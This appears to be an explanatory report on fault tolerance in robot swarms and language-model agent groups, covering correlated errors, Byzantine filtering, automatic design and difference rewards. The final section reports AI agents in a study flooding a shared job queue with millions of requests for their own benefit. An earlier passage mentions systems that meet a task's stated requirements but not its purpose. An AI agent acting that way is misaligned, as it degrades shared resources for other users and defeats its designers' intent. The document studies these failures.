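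The table contains reasoned predictions, which Winfield and Nembrini did not test by breaking real robots. They took "a few" to mean under 5% of the swarm, although their simulations suggested that the swarm could tolerate more. A companion paper by Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, shows a simulated swarm of 30 robots, where under 5% means a single robot.

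The companion paper describes fault tolerance in swarms as something that, in a sense, "comes for free", without special effort by the designer. Measuring it proved harder. The simplest formula treats the swarm as working if any robot works, which makes no sense for this task because one robot cannot surround a beacon. Winfield and Nembrini proposed the k-out-of-n model for future study but added that it was unclear how to determine k, the minimum number of working robots. There may be no exact minimum, because a swarm with too few robots to work normally may still surround the beacon with a few gaps or take longer than usual.

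They did try a formula that separates dead robots from those with failed motors. If a robot has probability u of a motor failure and v of dying completely, the reliability of a swarm of N robots is

R = (1 − u)^N − v^N

For u = 0.001 and v = 0.1, the best swarm size is three or four. Reliability is about 0.996 with three robots and falls to 0.970 with 30, because each additional robot is another whose motors could fail and anchor the swarm. The formula is pessimistic because it counts any motor failure as a failure of the swarm, though in some simulations the other robots pulled free. It also treats three robots as enough for a task that needs many more. But it shows why adding robots does not always make a swarm more reliable.

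### Removing robots in the middle of a task

Newer experiments go beyond reasoning about faults and take robots out while the swarm is working. PhySwarm, a control system that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, treats a swarm somewhat like a fluid. Its density changes as robots move towards targets, spread out from crowded areas and switch between roles. Each robot feeds what it senses locally, along with a memory of earlier steps, into a neural network, which sets the strength of these three effects. The researchers made robots fail partway through three simulated tasks:

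- In foraging, robots search for food, carry it to a nest and reuse the trails they build up. After the failures, the total delivered kept rising, but more slowly, because fewer robots were carrying food.
- In navigation, robots in a circular formation squeeze through a narrow corridor and form a circle again. The failures pushed the formation out of shape, more so when more robots failed. The remaining robots then reorganised and the error fell again.
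- In search and rescue, some robots form a communication chain between a base and a target while others search or respond. Jin and colleagues measured connectivity with a number that is above zero only while every robot can reach every other through some chain of links. It dropped after the failures but stayed above zero in every condition they tested.

In all three tasks, the swarm performed less well but kept working, as one would hope when members are interchangeable. A k-out-of-n model cannot represent this gradual loss because it treats a system as either working or failed.

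These results may not hold for other losses or tasks. A chain can hold together without anyone reaching the target in time. Jin and colleagues tested failures in simulation, then used real robots to confirm the main patterns of behaviour. They proved that the network's outputs stay within fixed limits and that the swarm can be steered under certain conditions, but not that it will finish a task after arbitrary losses. Their method also estimates a smooth density from the positions of individual robots. Heavy losses leave a swarm small, sparse or fragmented, and the researchers warn that the estimates become less reliable under those conditions.

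### One cause, many failures

The calculations so far assume that members fail independently. This is reasonable for worn motors and flat batteries, but a mistake in shared control software would be present in every robot that runs it. Winfield and Nembrini wrote that a fully distributed swarm "has no common-mode failure point", meaning no single fault can bring down the whole system. However, their robots were identical and ran the same control software. Their table covers control failures in only a few robots at a time, because they treated design errors as a separate problem. The robots in PhySwarm also share one trained network.

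A common-cause failure is one cause that makes many members fail together. Return to the ten members, each of which works with probability 0.9, and add a 5% chance of an event that stops them all, such as a bad software update. The group now works only if the event does not happen and at least seven members survive their individual faults:

R = 0.95 × 0.987 ≈ 0.938

The shared cause raises the probability of failure from about 1.3% to 6.2%. Two more members would raise the reliability to just under 0.95, which is the maximum, so adding more after that would make almost no difference. The shared cause affects the calculation in the same way as an unreliable controller would, even though the swarm has no controller. If members share every cause of failure, they all work or all fail, so a group of any size is exactly as reliable as one member.

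### Copies of one language model

Swarms of language-model agents often consist of copies of the same model, which can behave almost identically. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at once, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another swarm, the researchers asked each agent to create something impressive. Over half chose to build either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

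Choosing the same name is not an error in itself, so these observations show similar behaviour more than shared failure. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured errors directly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 15 open models 529 questions requiring a rough numerical estimate, and collected about 2.5 million answers from teams of up to 30 agents before the agents had any contact with each other. Across questions, the errors of two agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

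A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the number of independent members that a group of N is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the correlation between agents' errors is r = 0.906, 30 agents are equivalent to only 1.10 independent agents. Averaging the answers of 30 agents reduced the error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single agent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the errors had been independent and centred on the right answer.

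The agents had not influenced one another, and their answers to each question scattered around the model's typical answer as independent draws would. That typical answer was often wrong, and averaging can remove only the scatter. Three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so the agents' greater agreement did not mean that their answers were more reliable.

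Li and Hai (2026) found a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code, and estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that determine each vote. For repeated samples from the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and a majority vote among three samples gained almost nothing.

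Li and Hai also derived how far a majority vote can go in a simplified committee of equally accurate members. As the committee grows without limit, its error approaches

F(−z / √r)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point at which F equals the accuracy of one member. Suppose that each member is right 80% of the time and r is 0.6. The error then levels off at about 14%, compared with 20% for a single member. With independent members it would approach zero.

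### How far mixing models helps

Both studies found a correlation of about 0.6 between different models. Replacing some of a group's models with different ones therefore makes its failures less alike, but only up to a point.

Generated code shows the same limit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They then simulated majority votes among three or five programs and calculated the improvement as a share of what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

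| | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič: correlation of errors | 0.906 | 0.591 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič: independent agents that 30 are worth | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| Li and Hai: correlation of underlying scores | 1.00 (median) | 0.58 to 0.60 (mean) |
| Nogueira and colleagues: share of expected improvement, three programs | 27% | 44% |
| Nogueira and colleagues: share of expected improvement, five programs | 24% | 44% |

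Changing the model mattered more than changing the programming language, and rewording the prompt made little difference. A designer who gives ten copies of one model different instructions may therefore get less variety than expected.

Adding models brings rapidly diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the first five models supplied 90% of that. It was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. A family that supplies many of the models can also dominate the vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes combining each family's votes into one first, which helps under certain conditions but not when all families are the same size.

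A mixed group can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, but none of the mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best single-model team. In the code study by Nogueira and colleagues, the most reliable pair of models did slightly worse than its stronger member. These comparisons assume that someone already knows which model is best for the task. If no one does, a mixture at least avoids relying entirely on a poor model.

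It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure in code. They measured whether programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured whether models gave the same wrong answer, so the findings could both be true.

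Human programmers also make shared errors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

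Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and which two better partners could usually outvote. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, about as many as most of the other faulty programs did alone. Many of those programs made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents, and a group with two such programs voted for the wrong answer.

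## Members that stay active but faulty or misleading

A member that partially fails can do more harm than one that fails completely, because working members keep responding to it. The harm can spread through information as well as movement. If robots average their measurements, for example, one bad sensor can distort the results of healthy robots.

### Robots that anchor a swarm

Winfield and Nembrini predicted that a robot with failed motors could anchor its swarm in place. Bjerknes and Winfield (2012) tested this in *On fault tolerance and scalability of swarm robotic systems* by making robots fail in a real swarm of ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that had to travel together towards an infrared beacon.

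Each robot turns away from any other that comes too close. If it has not done so for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards its estimate of the centre of the nearby robots. Its sensor detects whether the beacon is in view, but not which direction the beacon is in. Robots at the front can see the beacon and block the view of those behind. The ones that see it keep slightly further from their neighbours, and this difference moves the whole group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. This movement does not occur with fewer than five robots.

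The researchers compared complete failures with motor failures, in which a robot stops moving but keeps sensing and signalling. They measured the time from the failure until the last robot in the moving group got clear of the failed ones, which they called self-repair time. The baseline was the time the swarm would need to leave behind a robot that did not slow it down. They ran each case ten times.

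| Failure | Mean self-repair time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 s, with only 6 of 10 runs reaching the beacon |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, while one with failed motors delayed it by more than nine minutes, though times varied widely between runs. With two motor failures, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

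To find out what this means for bigger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield started from the k-out-of-n model, with k set at five and an average of eight hours between failures for each robot. On those figures, a swarm of ten starts to become unreliable after about 100 minutes, and adding robots would always help. But the model ignores the time the swarm spends getting away from failed robots, and that time grows with the swarm. A swarm of N robots has a diameter proportional to √N, and it has to travel half that distance, on average, to leave a failed robot behind. Its speed is proportional to 1/√N. Dividing distance by speed gives

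self-repair time = S × N

The measured 879 seconds for ten robots makes S about 88 seconds per robot.

A larger swarm therefore takes longer to recover and has more robots that can fail in the meantime. Ten robots always coped with one motor failure but often couldn't cope with two, so the researchers assumed that a swarm needs 90% of its robots working. Reliability is the probability that no more than a tenth of them fail during one self-repair. In a swarm of ten, each robot has about a 3% chance of failing in that time, and the reliability is about 0.97. In a swarm of 40, self-repair takes almost an hour and each robot's chance of failing rises to 11.5%. The swarm can tolerate four failures, but the average number is between four and five, so its reliability is about 0.5.

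Using more reliable robots helps even where adding robots does not. Raising the average time between failures from 8 to 24 hours increases the swarm size at which reliability is 0.9 from 20 to 70 robots.

The exact figures are uncertain because they come from extrapolating results for ten robots to much larger swarms, assuming that the swarm stays circular and that every failure is of the worst kind. The direction of the effect is better supported than the number 40. Bjerknes and Winfield also limited the k-out-of-n approach to what they call team work, where the desired behaviour exists only when several robots interact. In parallel work, such as simple foraging, any robot could finish the job alone and the others only speed it up. A motor failure there may reduce output by little more than one robot's share, unless the stranded robot blocks the way.

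### Measuring tolerance one fault at a time

Even within one task, a swarm can cope well with some faults and badly with others. Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, therefore proposed that researchers test each kind of fault separately and state how many robots had it. They defined two measures:

robustness = change in performance + share of robots that failed

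fault tolerance = change in performance with the failed robots present − change with those robots removed

Both changes are fractions of the original performance, and a positive result is good. A swarm is robust if it loses a smaller share of its performance than of its robots. It is fault tolerant if it performs better with the failed robots present than it would without them.

Milner and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated warehouse in which 25 robots find requested items and carry them to a delivery area. Robots tell their neighbours how recently they were in that area, and a robot carrying an item heads for the neighbour with the most recent visit. Without faults, the swarm delivered 39 items in 500 seconds. The table shows how many items it delivered with one, two or three failed robots.

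| Fault | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots removed altogether | 39 | 35 | 36 |
| Always signal that they are in the delivery area | 41 | 38 | 35 |
| Cannot pick up items | 40 | 41 | 35 |
| Cannot communicate | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Cannot deliver items | 39 | 15 | 12 |

With three robots unable to communicate, robustness is about 0.15 and fault tolerance about 0.10, so the swarm passes both. With two robots unable to deliver, output falls by 62%, and the scores are about −0.54 and −0.51. The warehouse has to deliver items in the order requested, so a robot that holds the next item but cannot hand it over blocks all the others. One such robot did not change total output, so a test with a single failure would not have revealed the problem.

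Small differences in the table deserve less weight. When three robots send a false location signal, the swarm counts as robust but not fault tolerant because it delivers 35 items with the false signals and 36 without them. But removing three robots gave a better result than removing two, which suggests that chance alone can change the total by an item or more. The measures also use only the final output, so they do not show how long a swarm took to recover.

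### Detecting and repairing faulty robots

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune response, in which members detect faulty neighbours and stop them from doing harm. The usual method of detecting faults is a time-out, which treats a robot as failed if it does not answer a message. This finds dead robots but misses faulty ones that still answer. In one alternative, modelled on fireflies, robots flash their lights in step and suspect any neighbour that is out of time. In another, a robot simulates its neighbour's control program and checks whether the neighbour behaves as predicted.

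Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, replaced hand-written tests with machine learning. Each robot records how its neighbours move and how far they are from other robots. A trained classifier labels each neighbour as faulty or working, and the robots then share their labels and decide by majority vote. In simulation, this method often outperformed an earlier one that used six yes-or-no features with fixed thresholds, and it remained effective when a large share of the robots were faulty. But some of its data come from wheel speeds that each robot broadcasts about itself, which is reasonable for a robot with a broken part but not for one that sends false reports. Carminati and colleagues treat deliberate attacks as a separate problem.

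Faults that come and go are harder to detect because the robot may be working again by the time its neighbours check. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) had each robot maintain a backup communication path before any fault occurred. The robot compares the position data that arrive by the two paths. If the data conflict, it uses the backup until the fault clears. This kept intermittent faults from disrupting formations of 20 robots. However, all the paths lead to a leader robot, which the researchers assumed was free of faults in their tests. The robots choose their own leader, but this is still more centralised than the beacon swarm.

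Many faults develop slowly, as dirt builds up on a motor or a sensor loses range. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, used this gradual decline to get robots out of the way before they failed. In his detector, which is loosely modelled on the immune system, each robot stores five-second samples of its own behaviour, including its speed and power use, as "artificial antibodies". An antibody's score rises when it matches the robot's own recent behaviour and falls when it matches that of other robots. A high score therefore indicates behaviour common in one robot and rare in the rest. The detector is probably weak against common-cause failures, since a fault that changed every robot in the same way would lower the scores.

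O'Keeffe simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 foraging robots in which a robot with a suspected fault either drove back to base for repair or replacement, or shut down on the spot while the base sent out a new one. In 10 of the 11 settings with a result, swarms that sent robots home collected between 64% and 950% more than swarms that shut them down. The largest gain came in an arena with narrow corridors, which abandoned robots could block completely. Abandoned robots also tended to form clusters in open space. Working robots spent longer near a cluster while steering around it, so they were more likely to break down there and make it bigger. The exception was a swarm of five robots without global positioning, which was too small to maintain the chain of contacts it needed to navigate.

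Much of that advantage came from the detector's timing. It typically flagged a motor fault when the motor was at 63% of full condition, which is about right for a trip home but too early to scrap a robot. O'Keeffe therefore also compared his method with shutdown at the best possible moment, with perfect detection. Apart from the same group of five, his method's results then ranged from 16% worse to 50% better, and most were within a few percent. Returning to base still saves the robot, but it requires a place where someone can service it.

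### Discarding the most extreme values

A robot may move normally while sending false information. Engineers call a member "Byzantine" if its behaviour differs from what its designers intended, whether the cause is a programming error, a broken part or an attack. The damage it does depends on how the other members use its reports.

Suppose that agents have to agree on a number, such as a temperature or a heading, and each one repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours'. A single agent that never changes its value can bring all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a defence that uses only local information. The designers choose a number F, the most misbehaving neighbours that an agent should be able to withstand. At each step, every agent does the following:

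1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the values below its own, it discards the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages its own value with those that remain.

Suppose an agent has the value 5, its neighbours have 4, 5, 6 and 50, and F = 1. The plain average of all five values is 14. Under the rule, the agent discards 50 from above its own value and 4 from below it, then averages its own 5 with the remaining 5 and 6 to get about 5.3.

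The rule limits the damage liars can do but does not identify them. The discarded 4 may well have been honest, and if the liar had reported 5.9 instead of 50, the agent would have discarded the honest 6 and kept the false value. But if an honest agent has no more than F misbehaving neighbours, any false value higher than all the honest ones must be among the F largest, so the agent drops it. It drops false values lower than all the honest ones for the same reason. Honest agents therefore never leave the range of values in which they started, whatever the shape of the network, though a liar can still pull them towards one end of that range.

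Agents can stay in range and still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four, in which each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. The two groups start at different values. With F = 2, each agent discards the two values from the other group, so no agent ever changes its value and the groups never agree, even though no agent reports a false value. The network is well connected, since splitting it would require removing at least five of its eight agents.

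The network needs a different property, r-robustness, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), the rule brings honest agents to agreement if each has at most F misbehaving neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that for every F, there is a 2F-robust network in which the rule fails.

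If there are at most F misbehaving agents in the entire network, and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, LeBlanc and colleagues proved exactly what is required. For any two separate groups, one of these must hold:

- Every agent in one of the groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group.
- The two groups together contain at least F + 1 agents that each have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group.

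A designer can check this for a fixed network of sensors. In a moving swarm, links change constantly and no member sees the whole network, so the agents cannot easily tell whether the guarantee still applies.

### A shared ledger for robots

Robots that meet only occasionally may have too few neighbours for the filtering rule to work. With F = 1, an agent with a single neighbour discards that neighbour's value whenever it differs from its own, and so learns nothing. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, studied robots that were in contact with fewer than one other robot at a time on average, even in a group of 24. The robots collected their reports over time in a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Every robot keeps a copy, and a majority of the robots must agree on each addition.

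The robots had to estimate what share of a floor's tiles were white, and the correct answer was 25%. A robot has to spend digital tokens to submit an estimate. A program stored in the ledger compares the estimate with the swarm's current one and rewards the robot if the two are close. All robots also receive an allowance of tokens, but at longer and longer intervals. Those whose estimates keep failing the comparison eventually run out of tokens and can no longer influence the result.

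In tests with 24 real robots, up to nine of which always reported that no tiles were white, the median error with the ledger stayed below 2.2 percentage points. When a quarter of the swarm was faulty, the median error was under 2.1 points with the ledger and over 6.5 with plain averaging. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error with the ledger stayed below 3 points. Faulty robots made the swarm slower to settle on an answer. The system also penalised some honest robots. In one long simulation, two earned far fewer tokens than the rest because their early estimates, based on only a few readings, had been inaccurate.

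Strobel and colleagues acknowledged that smarter robots could get around their program, and Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) showed how in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. The program accepted any report within 10 percentage points of the swarm's estimate, and every robot could read that limit. Simulated robots that always reported 9 points below the estimate passed the check and pulled the estimate towards zero. The lowest value the program would accept fell with it. The program also failed when half of the swarm was faulty from the start. The false reports pushed the estimate so low that the program rejected correct reports from robots that joined later.

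Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot privately lists the robots it suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. They also let new robots join during the task, which makes it easier for faulty ones to get in, so newcomers had to contribute either one or ten valid estimates before they could vote.

The longer probation worked better. In one simulation, faulty robots kept joining a swarm of 12 healthy ones, with two more arriving for each robot removed. The faulty share rose as high as 80% with the long probation and 100% with the short one. When the researchers stopped adding faulty robots for the last 15 minutes, swarms with the long probation brought the faulty share back below a third. Under the short probation, newcomers had already voted out many honest robots, and the ledger could stall because too few were left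 to run it. Demonstrations with eight real robots, run once for each combination of settings, showed a similar pattern.

The vote also removed honest robots, partly because robots treated three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion. Honest estimates also become nearly identical as the swarm approaches the right answer, so robots could mistake honest members for colluders.

### Doubting a liar and believing a lone dissenter

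Filters and token rewards both favour reports that agree with the rest. This is a sensible defence when most members are honest and observe the same thing, but it works against a member who alone knows something important. Anthropic tested language-model agents on both sides of this problem.

In the lying-scout test, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only the partly overlapping reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent that any source might be unreliable. The agent can still find the liar, because false reports eventually conflict with those of the honest scouts. Accuracy generally fell as the scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of an ideal listener that ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts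 have contradicted it.

The hidden-fact test rewards the opposite response. Groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knows favour the right one. To succeed, an agent has to realise that its private information matters and mention it, and the others have to give it more weight than the apparent consensus. In 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, less often than a coin toss would. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty lay in combining the information.

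As Anthropic points out, making agents generally more or less trusting would improve one result and worsen the other. An agent quick to dismiss a lone dissenting report will resist the lying scout but also ignore a colleague with the decisive fact. The filtering rule has the same weakness, since it discards an extreme value whether it comes from a broken sensor or from the only agent close enough to a fire to measure the heat.

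Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the conflict is not absolute. The low scores on hidden facts may also come as much from agents not mentioning what they knew as from other agents not believing them, and more trust would not fix the first problem. Other scouts contradict the liar about things they have seen themselves, but nobody contradicts the holder of a hidden fact because nobody else has the information. An agent could therefore doubt claims that conflict with other reports while staying open to claims that are only unconfirmed, although a liar that understood this would lie only about things no one else could check.

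## When each agent does its job and the group does the wrong one

A swarm can miss its intended goal even when no member is broken or dishonest, because the local rules or rewards may not produce the group behavior the designers wanted.

### Working back from an outcome to a rule

Designers can find out what a local rule does by running the swarm and watching it. Finding a rule that produces a particular outcome is much harder. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen wrote in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) that no general method exists for breaking a desired group behaviour down into individual rules, so designers copy insects or use trial and error. Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues still knew of no general method in *Show me what you want* (2023), and attributed this to the many unpredictable interactions within a swarm.

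Part of the difficulty is that different rules can lead to the same outcome, as with the two scent-following rules for ants, and the same rule can lead to different outcomes in groups of different sizes, as with the beacon robots. Trial and error is also slow. Testing every combination of just ten values for each of the ten or so parameters in Reynolds's flock would take ten billion runs.

A local instruction may also leave out what should happen when something goes wrong. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms* describes surveillance drones that each survey one part of an area. If one drone fails, the others can all complete their tasks and still leave its part unsurveyed. To cover that part, they need a rule that refers in some way to the whole area.

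In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) call the search for rules that produce one particular behaviour a "puzzle", which designers can solve with enough time and expertise. They call the harder task of finding a method that works for many behaviours a "problem". The main approach to this problem is automatic design. Designers write an objective function, a formula that scores the swarm's performance, and a program searches for control software that scores well in simulation. In the evolutionary version, the program keeps the best controllers, randomly changes copies of them and tests again.

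With automatic design, engineers do not have to work out the rule themselves, but they still have to express what they want as a score. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015) point out in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that the real objective in evolutionary robotics is the behaviour, and the score is only a means of obtaining it. The same difficulty arises outside swarms. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many of them about systems that met a task's stated requirements but not its purpose.

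### A high-scoring flock that split up

In *Evolving flocking in embodied agents*, Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues (2019) turned Reynolds's three rules into a score for simulated robots. The score rewarded robots for staying close to their neighbours and sharing their heading, and penalised collisions. The first robots to evolve flocked only around their starting positions, because the score didn't reward travel. The researchers then added a reward for moving up to five metres away.

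The evolution ran 30 times, for 6,000 generations each, with swarms of 5 to 16 robots. The best controller averaged 2.70 points out of a theoretical maximum of 3, and its robots were well aligned. However, in almost half of the test runs, the swarm split into two groups. The score measured only how each robot moved relative to its neighbours, so robots in a breakaway flock could score about as high as those in the main one.

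When Ramos and colleagues changed the score to cover all the robots at once, the swarm stayed together. The robots still followed a local rule, since their sensors reached only 25 centimetres. Only the score, calculated after each simulation, used information about the whole swarm. In Reynolds's early version, by contrast, the boids' own rule used information about the whole flock.

Automatic design can also fail when the score is reasonable. Gomes and colleagues evolved controllers for five robots that had to share a charging station with room for one, using a score that mostly counted survivors. Ten of the 30 runs came close to the maximum score, but another ten never produced a workable solution. In some of the failed runs, a robot that found the station stayed there until the others ran out of energy. In others, all the robots kept almost still to save power. These behaviours rightly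 scored badly, but the search got stuck on them. A better search could fix those runs, but it would probably do little for the split flock, which already had a high score.

Another option is to show the program what the swarm should achieve. In Gharbi and colleagues' method, a user marks where the robots should end up, and the program infers a score from several such examples. In simulations of four tasks with 20 robots, this worked about as well as two methods that had the real objective function, although it used 50 times as many simulation runs. One task required the robots to spread out while keeping off three forbidden areas. The inferred score mainly rewarded having robots near those areas, which is not what most people would have written. The robots still behaved satisfactorily in all but two cases. Examples make a goal easier to express, but the designers may end up with a score they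 would not have chosen and find hard to interpret.

### A reward that rises when the group's does

Even when designers can measure how well the whole group is doing, they still have to decide what each agent should try to increase. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) call the group's measure the world utility, G, and an agent's own measure its private utility, g. They call a system "factored" if, whenever one agent alone changes what it does, g rises if and only if G rises. An agent in such a system cannot help itself at the group's expense.

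It might seem enough to choose private utilities that add up to G, but it isn't. Suppose that x agents use a shared communication channel and that each gains 10 − x, because every extra user slows down the rest. Agents that stay off the channel gain nothing. The group's gain is

G = x(10 − x)

An agent that considers only its own gain will join as long as it expects to gain something, so agents keep joining until there are nine on the channel. Each then gains 1, and the group gets 9. With five agents, each would gain 5 and the group would get 25.

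Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to reward each agent with the difference it makes, which is G minus what G would be without that agent. Without the x-th agent, x − 1 agents would each gain 11 − x, so its difference reward is

D = x(10 − x) − (x − 1)(11 − x) = 11 − 2x

| Agents on the channel | Gain of each | Gain of the group | Difference reward for the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
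| 3 | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |

The reward is positive for the fifth agent and negative for the sixth, so agents stop joining at five, where the group does best. The ninth agent's reward is −7 because it gains 1 but makes each of the other eight lose 1.

Difference rewards are factored because the amount subtracted, which is what the group would get without the agent, does not depend on what the agent does. Any change in the agent's behaviour therefore changes D and G by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer named this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

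Designers could instead give every agent the whole of G as its reward. This reward is also factored, and agents that knew how they affected G would again stop at five. But it is hard to learn from, because the other agents' actions change G too. Suppose an agent joins four others just as two of them leave. G falls from 24 to 21, so joining looks like a mistake. The difference reward is 5, which correctly shows that the group is better off with the agent on the channel. The difference reward removes much of the noise from other agents, but not all. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, rewards cannot both be factored and depend only on each agent's own move.

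### What agents would have to know

On the channel, an agent that has the formula can work out x from its own gain and calculate its difference reward without information from anyone else. In most tasks, the calculation requires knowing how the whole group is doing, which other agents this one affects, and what G would have been without those effects. Wolpert and Tumer simplify the last step by setting the affected states to zero and recalculating G, rather than simulating how events would have unfolded without the agent. Even this requires a record of what the whole system did.

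A swarm has no member with such a record. Its members could pass the information from neighbour to neighbour, but that takes messages and time, and the figures may be out of date when they arrive. Designers could add a central process to measure G and distribute rewards, but the swarm would then depend on that process. These problems are smaller if agents need rewards only during training. Ramos and colleagues used a central score to evolve their robots' controllers, which then ran without it. That works as long as the robots are used in conditions similar to those in training.

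Wolpert and Tumer used simulated data networks to test an approximation that needed less information. A learning program at each router decided where to send packets. They thought it was usually infeasible to tell every router how the whole network was performing, so they estimated which traffic a router's decision would affect and ignored how other routers might react. They called this estimate "clearly rather poor", but average costs per packet were up to 32% higher when each router instead chose the lowest-cost path for its own packets.

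The rough version also almost always avoided Braess' paradox, in which adding a link makes a network worse. In one example, six travellers split evenly between two roads, and each has a travel cost of 83. When a low-cost link is added between the roads, each traveller picks the route with the lowest cost and the shared stretches become crowded. The cost rises to 92 each, and no traveller can lower theirs by switching routes alone.

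Difference rewards have two limits that better information would not remove. They compare outcomes when a single agent changes its behaviour, so they may not help agents discover behaviours that only work when several agents adopt them together. If an object takes two robots to lift, a robot that tries alone adds nothing to G and gets no reward. Difference rewards also align agents with G, which may not be the intended goal. If G were the local flocking score that Ramos and colleagues used at first, robots perfectly aligned with G could still split into two flocks.

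### A flooded queue and matching prices

Language-model agents usually get their goals from a prompt, and nobody calculates how much each agent contributes to the group. Anthropic's August 2026 study includes several tests in which agents followed their own instructions with poor results for the group or for others.

In one test, agents had to get jobs through a queue on a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. As on the shared channel, each agent had a reason to add traffic and did not bear the delay it caused the others. Copies of one model also tend to choose the same tactic, which makes such a surge of requests more likely.

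Anthropic did not report how many jobs the system could have handled, so it is unclear how much harm the flood did. The researchers suggest a forum where agents could agree on rules for using the queue, but say its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motives and on how readily the model cooperates.

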